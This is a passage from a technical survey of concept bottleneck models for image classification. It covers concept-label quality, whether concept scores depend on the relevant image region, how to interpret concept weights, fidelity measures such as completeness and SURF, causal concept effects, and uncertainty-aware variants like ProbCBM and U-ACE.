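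*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives an idea of how often the zeros are false. It describes a similar labelling scheme for ImageNet with 4,751 concepts and another detector, OWLv2. In a sample of concepts that scored high for an image but that the detector had never searched for there, 72.9% were present. The overall share of false zeros is probably much lower, because the sample contained only high scores.

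The paper recommends treating such labels as unknown and leaving them out of the loss. This reduced accuracy only from 81.91% to 81.44%. De Santis and colleagues also train only on image–concept pairs that have a label. But if the detector searches for "yellow beak" only in species with yellow beaks, leaving out the unknown labels leaves few training images labeled as lacking a yellow beak. The detector should therefore also search some images from other classes.

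### Whether the score depends on the right part of the image

A score for tail colour should depend on the tail. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. They trained bottlenecks on CUB with Koh's joint and independent schemes, then applied three saliency methods to images where both models had predicted the concept correctly.

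The maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, those for "leg colour" missed the leg, and those for "bill shape" focused on the wrong areas. This also happened with independent training, where the model learns the concepts without class labels, so leakage from the class loss cannot be the only cause.

Saliency maps are weak evidence, however. Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing saliency methods might be unsuitable for concept bottlenecks, and later work has found that these maps often misrepresent what a model relies on. If a map doesn't highlight the leg, either the concept score or the map could be wrong.

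In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) changed the image and measured how the concept prediction responded, instead of using saliency maps. In one test they blacked out either the part that a concept refers to or a part belonging to an unrelated concept. The table gives the average change in the prediction, on a scale from 0 to 1. For COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the concepts were ten kinds of object.

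| Dataset | Model | Concept's own part covered | Unrelated part covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On CUB, covering the part a concept refers to had almost the same effect as covering an unrelated part. In one example, the model's prediction of a bird's tail colour stayed the same after the tail was covered. The difference between covering the relevant part and an unrelated one was larger on COCO, where the concepts are separate objects.

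The group's explanation is that the model infers the tail's colour from the head and body. They also derived a bound on how accurate such a shortcut can be. Suppose there are *s* clues from other concepts, each of which appears in at least a share β of the images and indicates the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − α. A predictor that uses only these clues can then have an error of at most

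$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

With ten clues, α = 0.05 and β = 0.3, this is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. The model could therefore predict the tail colour correctly 92% of the time without using the tail. The second term assumes that the clues occur independently, but a bird's features often do not.

The CUB labels especially encourage this shortcut because the majority vote gave all birds of a species the same labels. A model that infers the tail colour from the species therefore scores better on them than one that looks for the tail.

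Raman and colleagues also looked for the largest difference in a concept's predicted value between images with the same true value for that concept. Training data with more varied combinations of concepts reduced this difference on synthetic images, CUB and COCO. This suggests training a PCBM's "striped" concept on images of shirts, fish and curtains as well as zebras.

Their harshest test searched for changes outside a concept's relevant region that most altered the concept's prediction. The images contained triangles and squares whose shapes were independent of one another, so models could not learn to use one shape as a shortcut for predicting another. Although every model had perfect concept accuracy, the changes moved the predictions by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in seven-layer networks. But deliberately constructed changes can make most neural networks predict wrongly,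 so this result does not show that the scores are wrong on ordinary images.

In *SL-CBM*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a bottleneck that computes a map for each concept as part of its prediction. They compared it with PCBMs and with CSS, a CLIP-based bottleneck from 2024. The comparison used RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 photographs with outlines for 18 attributes. They measured overlap as the area shared by the map and the outline, divided by the area covered by either. They also weighted the results by classification accuracy.

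The average overlap was 16.2% for SL-CBM, 17.1% for CSS and 4.7% to 6.2% for the PCBMs. The paper reports that SL-CBM is better at locating concepts, but on the measures that use outlines, its concept maps beat those of CSS only when the overlapping area is divided by the area of the map alone (44.6% against 39.3%), which favours small maps. The PCBM and CSS maps came from Grad-CAM, a saliency method, which may partly explain their low overlap.

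Testing with photographs that really lack the part is cleaner because it requires no saliency maps or black patches. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested CLIP this way and found that its scores for a part hardly changed when the part was missing.

### The order of the tests

De Santis and colleagues write that the field still has no systematic way to check whether a model has learned its concepts as intended. The tests below can each catch only some failures, so it makes sense to start with those that need no concept labels for the task's images.

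| Step | Test | Concept labels needed? | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check how the training labels were made | No | The labeller searched for a concept only in certain classes |
| 2 | Train a classifier to tell concept images from task images, if they come from different sources | No | It separates them easily |
| 3 | Look at the highest- and lowest-scoring task images for each concept | No | The images share something other than the concept |
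| 4 | Cover the concept's own part, then an unrelated part | No, but the positions of the parts | Both have about the same effect |
| 5 | Replace the learned predictor with the correct rules, for example from a field guide to birds | No, if the rules are known; class labels are enough | Task accuracy drops sharply |
| 6 | Measure concept accuracy and AUC on a sample of task images, including images of the same class with and without the concept | Yes | Accuracy is no better than always answering "absent", or AUC is close to 50% |
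| 7 | Compare any surrogate labels with the true labels from step 6 | Yes | The errors cluster in certain classes or backgrounds |

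## What a concept weight means

Researchers usually explain a finished bottleneck by listing the largest weights for each class. In the skin-lesion model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, the concepts with the largest weights towards "malignant" are blue-whitish veil, atypical pigment network and irregular streaks, and those with the largest towards "benign" are typical pigment network, regular streaks, and regular dots and globules. Both lists agree with medical knowledge. In their CIFAR-100 model, the top concepts for "rose" are "flower", "thorns" and "red".

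The weights in such a list describe the bottleneck exactly. On their own, they don't show that the original network uses veils, or that a veil makes a lesion more likely to be cancer. Even as a description of the bottleneck, they are easy to misread.

### Contributions to a single prediction

A weight is the same for every image, while a contribution (score times weight) is specific to one prediction. The table gives an invented example for the class "red-headed woodpecker", with scores standardized over the training images.

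| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| a red head | 2.5 | 0.9 | 2.25 |
| a rosy breast | −1.2 | −0.5 | 0.60 |
| black-and-white wings | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| a long tail | 0.8 | −0.25 | −0.20 |

The contributions add up to 2.77. With a constant of −0.10, the logit is 2.67.

In an example from Oikarinen and colleagues' CUB model, "a red head" contributed most to the prediction, and the lack of a rosy breast made the model more confident. A rosy breast has a negative weight for this species, and the bird's score for it is below average and therefore negative, so multiplying the two gives a positive contribution. The chart labels that bar "NOT a rosy breast".

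In these charts, "NOT" means only that the standardized score is negative. A woodpecker with its head turned away could get a bar for "NOT a red head" with a negative contribution. The group's diagrams of class weights confusingly use the same label for a negative weight, so "NOT a tail" under "automobile" means that a high score for "a tail" lowers the score for that class.

Without the sparsity penalty, a chart of the largest contributions can leave out nearly all of a class's logit. A dense version of the group's ImageNet model gave a photograph of a toy poodle a logit of 25.29 for "miniature poodle", and the ten largest contributions accounted for almost none of it.

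### Only differences between classes count

The skin lesion in the first section scored 1.2 for veil, 0.5 for irregular streaks and 0.6 for typical pigment network. The veil's weights were 1.0 towards "malignant" and 0 towards "benign", and the two logits were 1.6 and 0.6. Adding 2 to both of the veil's weights raises the logits to 4.0 and 3.0. Their difference is still 1.0, so the softmax probability of "malignant" is still 73%. The probabilities for every other image also stay the same. But the veil now contributes 3.6 of the malignant logit's 4.0, or 90%, up from 75%.

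A concept's percentage of one class's logit therefore has no fixed meaning, but its contribution to the difference between two classes' logits is the same with either set of weights. The veil adds 1.2 to the "malignant" logit minus the "benign" logit, the streaks add 0.4 and the typical pigment network subtracts 0.6, for a total difference of 1.0.

The sparsity penalty picks one set of weights from the many equivalent ones. With many classes, the penalty is usually lowest when most classes have a weight of zero for a given concept. A zero then means that the concept favours that class no more or less than a typical class. With two classes, weights of 1 and 0 have almost the same penalty as 0.5 and −0.5, so it matters little whether the veil appears as evidence for "malignant" or against "benign".

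Oikarinen and colleagues give an example from two similar ImageNet classes, "orange" and "lemon". The concept "citrus fruit" has a large weight for both, so it separates them from other classes but does little to separate them from each other. The model tells them apart using concepts for orange colours, which favour "orange", and concepts for yellow colours and limes, which favour "lemon".

A weight also depends on the scale of its concept's score, which the PCBM formula doesn't standardize. A ranking of PCBM weights may therefore partly reflect how much each score varies. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its score gives a fairer ranking.

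### Overlapping concepts share their weight

GPT-3's concept list for CIFAR-10 contained both "four wheels" and "4 wheels" before filtering. Suppose that the two have identical scores and that "automobile" needs a total weight of 0.8 on them. The model can give 0.8 to one and 0 to the other, or 0.4 to each, without changing any prediction. In the form that Yuksekgonul and colleagues use, which has no factor of ½, the elastic-net penalties with α = 0.99 are

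$$0.99\times 0.8 + 0.01\times 0.8^2 = 0.7984, \qquad 0.99\times(0.4+0.4) + 0.01\times(0.4^2+0.4^2) = 0.7952.$$

The even split has the lower penalty, but only by 0.4%. Two real concepts never have exactly the same scores, and if one fits slightly better, that can easily outweigh such a small difference and give it the whole 0.8. A concept with zero weight may therefore be as closely tied to the class as the concept with the largest weight. The penalty does rule out extreme splits such as 1.8 and −1.0, which would also leave the predictions unchanged but have a penalty of about 2.81.

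In the unfiltered CIFAR-10 model, the three largest weights for "automobile" belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car", so the model probably split one concept's weight among near-synonyms. A reader can partly correct for this by adding up the weights of near-synonyms.

There is little published evidence on how stable the weights are. The best evidence comes from the second GPT-3 list for ImageNet, which left 4,380 concepts instead of 4,523 and hardly changed accuracy. Oikarinen and colleagues compared the two models' explanations for two random images. For one image, both models relied on "wipes" and "toiletries", but with different contributions, and some other concepts appeared in only one explanation. Two images are too few to estimate how common such changes are.

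Yuksekgonul and colleagues repeated their experiments with ten random seeds, and Oikarinen and colleagues trained their models three times, but both report only how much accuracy varied. The weights can change even when accuracy is stable, as in the example of the wheels. If the concept scores stay fixed, a new seed should make little difference, because the elastic net has a single best set of weights. More of the variation in the weights probably comes from the concept list, the example images behind the concept vectors and the training images, and this is a reason to put error bars on the weights.

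### Missing concepts change the weights of the others

A concept's weight also depends on what is not on the list. Suppose a number *t* equals *a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are standardized scores with a correlation of 0.6. A linear model with both concepts gives each a weight of 1. If *b* is missing, the best weight for *a* is

$$1 + 0.6\times 1 = 1.6,$$

because *a* now also stands in for part of *b*. The sign can change too. If *t* is *a* + 2*b* and the correlation is −0.6, removing *b* changes the weight of *a* from 1 to 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2.

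*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) studies how a missing concept can disturb the relations between known ones. In its example, a traveller knows only the distances to the North Pole and the South Pole. On the surface, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other, but going deeper shortens both distances. A traveller with no concept of depth cannot explain how both could shrink at once.

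They simulated this round world 50 times, along with a flat one in which depth leaves both distances unchanged. Each time, they compared the concept vectors of a bottleneck model with directions that a sparse autoencoder had found in the same embeddings. Their score for contradictions was higher in the round world (p = 0.005), but only when the comparison accounted for how much each direction mattered for the task. When they used plain angles between vectors, the scores did not differ significantly between the two worlds.

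In real language and vision tasks, adding the missing concept rearranged the concept vectors the models had already learned. These models learned their concepts and the task jointly. In a PCBM, the concept vectors would stay fixed and the weights would change instead, so this is only indirect evidence about PCBM weights.

### When the sign misleads

Overlapping vectors can give a concept a negative weight even when moving towards it makes the class more likely. Take the vectors $c_1 = (1,0)$ and $c_2 = (1,1)$ from earlier, and a class whose logit is $f_1 + 2f_2$ for an embedding $(f_1, f_2)$. The PCBM scores are $s_1 = f_1$ and $s_2 = (f_1+f_2)/2$, so

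$$f_1 + 2f_2 = -1\cdot s_1 + 4\cdot s_2.$$

The first concept has a weight of −1, which looks like evidence against the class. The table shows what happens when the embedding moves.

| Change in the embedding | Change in $s_1$ | Change in $s_2$ | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), along $c_1$ | +1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| (1, 1), along $c_2$ | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| (1, −1) | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Moving along $c_1$ raises the logit because it also raises the second score. The weight of −1 describes only the last row, where the first score rises and the second stays the same. If the concepts were "striped" and "zebra-like", that row would describe an image that is more striped but no more zebra-like. Such images may be rare or nonexistent.

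Kim and colleagues used concept vectors to measure the slope of the logit along a concept, in the method called testing with CAVs (TCAV). With $z_c$ for the logit of class *c*, the sensitivity to concept *j* at an embedding *f* is

$$S_{c,j}(f) = \nabla z_c(f)\cdot c_j.$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this slope is positive. In a PCBM, whose weights are $W_{ci}$, the slope is

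$$S_{c,j} = \sum_i W_{ci}\,\frac{c_i\cdot c_j}{c_i\cdot c_i}.$$

If the concept vectors are perpendicular, only the term for concept *j* remains and the slope equals the weight. In the example, the slope along $c_1$ is −1 × 1 + 4 × ½ = 1. A PCBM's slope doesn't depend on the image, so its TCAV score can only be 0 or 1 and gives no information beyond the sign of the slope. For an earlier layer of an ordinary network, the slope varies between images.

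The weight gives the effect of correcting one concept score by hand while holding the others fixed, whereas the slope gives the effect of making the embedding resemble the concept more, which can also change the other scores.

A concept's linear weight and its average slope can both miss a concept that matters only in combination with another. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an exclusive-or, where the class is present if exactly one of two concepts is. One smooth version of this rule is $a + b - 2ab$, where *a* and *b* are 1 when the corresponding concept is present and 0 when it is absent. Its slope in *a* is 1 − 2*b*, which is +1 when the second concept is absent and −1 when it is present, so the average slope is zero if the second concept is present half the time. If the two concepts are independent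 and each is present half the time, a linear predictor fitted to this class would give both a weight of zero, although together they determine the class.

### An exact description of the bottleneck

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, proved that contributions have an unambiguous meaning when the predictor is linear apart from a constant. They compared three ways of measuring a contribution:

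- *Occlusion* sets one score to zero and measures how far the logit falls.
- *Insertion* starts with all scores at zero, restores one and measures how far the logit rises.
- *Gradient times input* multiplies the slope for a score by the score.

In a linear predictor, all three equal the concept's weight times its score. The logit is the sum of these products over all concepts, plus the constant. For the woodpecker's red head, each of the three is 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25.

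Occlusion and insertion can disagree when the predictor is nonlinear. If the logit is the product of two concept scores and both are 1, the logit is 1. Occlusion gives each concept a contribution of 1, for a total of 2. Insertion gives each concept 0, because one score alone cannot raise the product. The three-layer network that Koh and colleagues used for knee x-rays can produce this disagreement, but a PCBM cannot because its predictor is linear.

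The weights of a PCBM thus describe it by construction, with no need for experimental evidence. In a PCBM-h, they describe only the part without the residual.

### Evidence about the original network

A hospital might keep its original network and use the PCBM only to explain the network's answers. The weights are then useful only if the PCBM is faithful to the original network, meaning that the two models compute their answers in a similar way.

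Similar accuracy is weak evidence that a PCBM makes the same predictions as the original network. On CUB, the original network was 61.2% accurate and the PCBM 58.8%, so they could disagree on anywhere from 2.4% to 80% of the images. They would disagree on 2.4% if the PCBM was right only where the original was, and both gave the same wrong answer whenever both were wrong. The figure would be 80% (38.8% + 41.2%) if they never made a mistake on the same image.

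Yeh and colleagues proposed a more direct measure, the completeness of a set of concepts. They freeze the original network and train a small network *g* to rebuild the activations of one layer from the concept scores. The rest of the original network, *h*, then computes the class from the rebuilt activations. With *A* for accuracy and $A_{\text{random}}$ for the accuracy of guessing, completeness is

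$$\eta = \frac{A_{\text{concepts}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{random}}}.$$

Completeness is 0 if predictions from the concepts are no more accurate than guessing, and 1 if they are as accurate as the original network's. In one experiment, the original network classified film reviews as positive or negative with an accuracy of 0.9. Four discovered concepts had a completeness of 0.97, which means an accuracy of about 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4 = 0.89.

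Completeness is a property of a set of concepts rather than of any single concept. If the output is the exclusive-or of several independent concepts, leaving out just one reduces completeness from 1 to 0.

The group also tested whether the film-review network responds to the concepts by adding five short text fragments typical of a concept to the end of every test review. The average predicted score fell from 0.516 to 0.103 and 0.364 with fragments from the two negative concepts, and rose to 0.594 and 0.678 with fragments from the two positive ones. This test gives better evidence about the original network than completeness does, because the group changed the input and observed the network itself.

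Completeness compares the predictions with the true labels, so two models can reach the same accuracy through different answers. Kůr and colleagues compare the outputs instead. They consider methods that rebuild the embedding from the concept scores, and show that

$$\text{MCE} \ \le\ \text{FE} \ \le\ L\cdot\text{RE}.$$

The reconstruction error (RE) is the typical distance between an embedding and its rebuilt version. The fidelity error (FE) is the typical difference between the original logits and the logits the original final layer computes from the rebuilt embedding. The model completeness error (MCE) is the smallest difference from the original logits that any predictor could achieve using these concept scores. *L* is the largest factor by which the final layer can magnify an error.

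For the logit $f_1 + 2f_2$, *L* is the length of the vector (1, 2), about 2.24. If the reconstruction of (2, 1) is (2, 0.5), the reconstruction error is 0.5, so the logit can change by at most 2.24 × 0.5 = 1.12. It actually changes by 1, from 4 to 3.

A PCBM's predictor is only one of the predictors that MCE covers, and it is trained on the true labels, not the original network's outputs. A small MCE therefore shows that some predictor on these concepts could imitate the network, but not that the PCBM's predictor does.

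### A linear test of fidelity

In 2026, Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, objected that earlier tests compute the output in a far more complicated way than the explanation suggests. If a user sees concepts and their importances, they argue, a simple sum of those should reproduce the output. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), computes each logit as

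$$\hat y_c = \sum_k \alpha_{c,k}\, s_{c,k},$$

where $s_{c,k}$ is the score of concept *k* for class *c* and $\alpha_{c,k}$ is its importance. SURF then compares the result with the original network's output over all classes, both as logits and as probabilities. For probabilities, the error for one image is

$$\tfrac12\sum_c |p_c - \hat p_c|,$$

averaged over the images. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If a PCBM gives "malignant" 73% and the original network gives it 90%, both make the same diagnosis but the error is 0.17.

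Kumar and Ahuja tested SURF and two earlier measures on explanations whose quality they knew in advance. They took an image classifier for 101 kinds of object and used its own final layer as a perfect explanation. They then randomized the importances, and finally the concept vectors too. The table gives the probability error under each measure. ICE rebuilds the embedding from the concept scores and passes it to the original final layer.

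| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness (Yeh and colleagues' method) | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| ICE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

Only SURF's score worsened steadily as the explanation got worse. The other two methods ignore the importances, so randomizing the importances did not change their scores. The completeness method rated the fully random explanation best, which suggests that its trained network, with a million parameters, can hide the quality of the concepts. The test covered only one classifier, but the result fits the earlier finding that a trained predictor can extract a great deal of information from random directions.

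With random importances, SURF's sum still gave the same top class as the network for 97.5% of the images. Agreement on the top class is therefore also a poor test of an explanation.

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods that discover concepts without labels, using five concepts per class. On the same 101 classes, a sparse autoencoder did best, with a probability error of 0.195 and the same top class as the network for 99.2% of the images. The next best method had an error of 0.384. In another test, where a network estimated people's ages from photographs, the sum from the autoencoder's concepts differed from the network's estimate by 3.67 years on average. With more concepts, four of the seven methods barely improved or became worse. They conclude that none of the seven is faithful.

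These methods are not PCBMs, so the numbers do not apply to PCBMs, but the same test is easy to run on one because a PCBM already computes its logits as a sum of contributions. A builder can compare the PCBM's probabilities for all classes with the original network's on the same images. If they differ as much as in this benchmark, the PCBM's weights explain the network poorly. A builder who needs an explanation of the original network could also fit the predictor to that network's outputs instead of the true labels.

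Even a perfect match would not show which concepts the network uses. The logit $f_1 + 2f_2$ has weights of −1 and 4 on the scores for (1, 0) and (1, 1), but weights of 1 and 2 on the scores for (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both versions reproduce every output, but the weight on (1, 0) is negative in one and positive in the other. SURF applies only to the final layer, so it cannot test how the network computed the embedding.

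### A bottleneck that replaces the network

If the bottleneck itself makes the decisions, it doesn't matter whether the original network would have used the same concepts. Kumar and Ahuja accept that a model with a built-in explanation needs no separate test of faithfulness, and they describe concept bottleneck models as replacements for the original network. If a hospital diagnoses patients with the PCBM, for example, the model's weights on the veil and the streaks produce the diagnosis.

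This argument is a good defence of a deployed PCBM, but it covers only the step from concept scores to classes. The backbone that computes the score for "blue-whitish veil" is as hard to inspect as it was without the bottleneck, and the score may depend on something other than a veil.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) extends the exact sums to the rest of the network. It uses B-cos layers, whose output is a weighted sum of their input, with weights that depend on the image. A sparse autoencoder inside the network supplies the concepts, and the later layers receive only its reconstruction. The concept contributions therefore add up to the logit, and the pixel contributions add up to each concept score. In one example, an early-layer concept for the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the logit for "school bus". However, the weights change from image to image, so a class has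 no single table of weights. The method also requires a specially built network, while a PCBM works with almost any backbone.

### Causes in the model, the picture and the world

Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that their concept weights may not reflect causal effects. A causal effect here could mean the effect of changing a concept's score inside the model or of changing the concept in reality. Koh and colleagues stress that their interventions change only the score. They give the example of swelling, which could be closely associated with arthritis without causing it. A bottleneck can use swelling to predict arthritis, and correcting a wrong swelling score can improve the prediction, but causing swelling in a healthy knee would not give the patient arthritis.

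Between the score and the patient lies the picture. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, ask how a classifier's output would change if a concept appeared in the image or disappeared from it while everything else stayed the same. For a classifier *f*, an image *I* and a concept *C*, they define the causal concept effect as

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C,f) = \mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=0)].$$

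The *do* means that someone sets the concept, rather than selecting images that already have it. Suppose most photographs with bicycles also contain cars. A classifier could give higher bicycle scores to pictures with cars without relying on the cars. Editing the cars out would reveal this, because the bicycle score would stay the same.

In a PCBM, such an edit changes the logit by

$$\sum_j W_{cj}\,\Delta s_j,$$

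where $\Delta s_j$ is the change in the score of concept *j*. Suppose "car" has a weight of 0.4 towards "bicycle" and "road" has a weight of 0.6. Removing a car lowers the "car" score by 2 and raises the "road" score by 0.5, because more of the road is visible. The logit changes by −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5, but the weight of "car" alone suggests −0.8.

Goyal and colleagues tested their idea on images that they could edit exactly. In one set, each image showed a red or green bar, and the classifier had to say whether it was horizontal or vertical. In another, they pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers. They varied how often the concept (the colour red or the object) occurred in each class. The "difference in averages" in the table compares images that have the concept with images that don't, without any editing.

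| Images | Concept in class 1 / class 2 | True effect | Difference in averages | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Rooms | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the classifier ignored colour, yet its TCAV score for colour was 0.76. The score measures how often a slope is positive, not how steep it is, so its size can't be compared directly with the true effect. Even so, 0.76 wrongly suggests that colour had a consistent influence. This is probably because the example images for "red" contained more horizontal bars, so the concept vector also picked up direction.

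A PCBM that learns its concepts from such images could give "red" a weight for the same reason. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that their weights for COCO-Stuff revealed which objects tend to occur together in the training data. Photographs of wine glasses there often include a dining table. A positive weight for "dining table" would correctly describe a bottleneck that counts tables as evidence of wine glasses. But the original network might not use tables this way, and the weight would not mean that tables cause wine glasses to be present.

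Most photographs are hard to edit exactly, so Goyal and colleagues also trained an image generator that takes the concept as an input. It produces pairs of images that should differ only in the concept, and the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two images estimates the concept's effect. For the bars in the table, the estimates were 0.02, 0.44 and 0.59, close to the true values. They also tested classifiers trained on biased sets of portraits. When 95% of the women and 5% of the men in the training set wore glasses, the classifier gave one portrait with glasses an 88% probability of showing a woman, and the generated version without glasses 40%. When 60% of the women and 40% of the men wore glasses, removing the glasses from another portrait lowered the probability only from 94% to 92%.

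The generator can learn the same false associations as the classifier and, for example, add a car whenever it draws a bicycle. The group therefore recommends checking that the estimated effect of the class itself is large and that the estimated effect of a made-up concept, assigned to images at random, is close to zero. An estimate can pass both checks and still be wrong. Some concepts also cannot change alone. A lesion's pigment network stops being typical when it becomes atypical, so the effect of either concept always includes the effect of losing the other.

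## Uncertainty about concepts and weights

A PCBM gives every concept score and every weight as a single number with no margin of error. Such a number can be unreliable for three different reasons:

- The concept may not be visible in the image. If a branch covers a bird's tail, no score for "grey tail" deserves much trust, however good the model is.
- The model may have learned the concept badly. A vector for "blue-whitish veil" learned from 50 pairs of images might point elsewhere if it came from another 50.
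- The weight may depend on which images happened to be in the training set. If "four wheels" and "4 wheels" have nearly the same scores, a refit on slightly different images can move the weight from one to the other.

Uncertainty about a concept vector or a weight is model uncertainty, which shrinks with more data. More concept images improve the vector, and more training images make the weight more stable. Neither helps when a tail is hidden in the image, because uncertainty about the tail is data uncertainty, which comes from the image itself.

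### ProbCBM

ProbCBM, which Kim and colleagues presented in *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, deals mainly with data uncertainty. It makes a prediction in three steps:

1. A shared backbone processes the image. For each concept *c*, a small module then computes a mean vector $\mu_c$ and a vector of variances $\sigma_c$. Together they define a normal distribution, $z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_c, \mathrm{diag}(\sigma_c))$, a cloud of possible positions for the image in that concept's own space.
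2. Each concept has two learned anchor points, $z_c^+$ for "present" and $z_c^-$ for "absent". The model draws several points from the cloud, converts each into a probability and averages the results. With *s* for the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a learned scale *a*, the probability for one point is
$$p(c=1\mid z_c) = s\big(a\,(\|z_c - z_c^-\| - \|z_c - z_c^+\|)\big).$$
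3. The model joins the sampled points of all concepts into one long vector *z*, and a linear layer maps it to a point $h = Qz + b$ in a class space. Every class has an anchor $g_k$ there, and its logit is $-d\,\|h-g_k\|$, where *d* is another learned scale. The model applies softmax and averages over the samples.

In a one-dimensional concept space with the "present" anchor at 1, the "absent" anchor at −1 and *a* = 2, a point at 0.5 is 1.5 away from "absent" and 0.5 away from "present", so its probability is *s*(2) = 88%. A narrow cloud centred on 0.5 also gives the concept a probability of about 88%. If the cloud is wide and the samples fall at −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, their probabilities are 12%, 88% and 98%, which average 66%.

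The model outputs a concept's uncertainty separately from its probability, as the geometric mean of the variances $\sigma_c$. Because the layer in step 3 is linear, the class point also has a normal distribution, with covariance $Q\Sigma Q^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the variances of all the concepts. The determinant of this covariance is the class uncertainty. High variance in the tail concept therefore makes the class uncertain only to the extent that the layer uses that concept.

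Training also happens in stages. The concept part minimizes the binary cross-entropy of the concept probabilities plus a penalty for differing from a standard normal distribution. For one dimension with mean μ and variance σ, this penalty is

$$\tfrac12\big(\sigma + \mu^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma\big).$$

It grows without limit as σ approaches zero, which stops the clouds from collapsing into points. The class part then learns with ordinary cross-entropy. Training randomly replaces a concept's sampled point with the anchor for its true label, to keep the class part from learning from wrong concepts.

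ProbCBM is trained with concept labels and is not a sparse linear predictor on a frozen network, so it cannot provide error bars for a PCBM's weights.

Kim and colleagues tested it on CUB and AwA2. For AwA2, they kept only the 45 of 85 attributes that are visible in a picture. The table includes a version that uses single points instead of distributions, and the 2022 concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a learned vector that may carry information beyond whether the concept is present.

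| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 224-pixel images | Ordinary concept bottleneck | 95.0% | 67.0% |
| | ProbCBM with single points | 95.0% | 67.7% |
| | ProbCBM | 94.9% | 68.0% |
| CUB, 299-pixel images | Ordinary concept bottleneck | 95.6% | 70.8% |
| | CEM | 95.4% | 75.9% |
| | ProbCBM | 95.6% | 71.8% |
| AwA2 | Ordinary concept bottleneck | 97.5% | 87.7% |
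| | ProbCBM with single points | 97.5% | 88.0% |
| | ProbCBM | 97.5% | 88.0% |

The distributions do not lower accuracy and barely raise it. The gain of 0.3 points on CUB is no larger than the variation between runs.

To test whether the uncertainty responds to missing information, the researchers hid parts of images. In synthetic images of four handwritten digits, where each digit was a concept, covering the top half of a digit raised the uncertainty of that digit and of the class. On CUB, they removed a 64-pixel square from the centre of each photograph. This raised uncertainty for a larger share of images in ProbCBM than in an ordinary bottleneck, a CEM or a bottleneck with dropout, which switches off random units to get varying predictions. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers measured the other models' uncertainty differently, by the entropy of their probabilities.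 Larger squares and stronger hue changes raised ProbCBM's uncertainty further. The researchers also sorted the test images into ten groups by uncertainty and found that the more uncertain groups had lower accuracy for both concepts and classes.

Covering the centre of the image with a square is a crude test because it does not show that hiding the tail affects the tail concepts in particular. In the covering experiments of Raman and colleagues, ProbCBM's concept probabilities moved by less than 0.01 on CUB, whichever part was covered. The variances may still have risen, but the probabilities alone would not have revealed that a part was hidden. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that ProbCBM often gives low uncertainty to concepts that look unclear to a person. This is only a warning, because the observation comes from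 a small number of images and the paper rescaled each model's uncertainty before comparing the models.

### Weights that allow for noisy scores

*Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) introduces U-ACE, the probabilistic method closest to a PCBM. U-ACE explains a trained network by fitting a linear model that predicts the network's logits, rather than the true labels, from concept scores. It gives each weight a margin of error.

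It first estimates how noisy each concept score is. Let cos θ be CLIP's similarity between an image and the name of the concept. U-ACE then searches the network's embedding space for the vector whose scores best match CLIP's across all images, and calls the cosine similarity between the two lists of scores cos α. A poor match suggests that the network does not represent the concept or that the concept is ambiguous. The true score should lie between cos(θ + α) and cos(θ − α), which is the range *m* ± *s* with

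$$m = \cos\theta\cos\alpha, \qquad s = \sin\theta\sin\alpha.$$

The average of *s* over the images is the concept's noise level $\varepsilon_k$. The second stage is a Bayesian linear regression, which starts from a prior belief about each weight and updates it with the data. The prior for concept *k* is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\lambda/\varepsilon_k^2$, so a noisy concept starts with a strong presumption that its weight is small. With $y_i$ for the network's logit on image *i*, the most probable weights minimize

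$$\beta\sum_i (y_i - w\cdot m_i)^2 + \frac1\lambda\sum_k \varepsilon_k^2 w_k^2,$$

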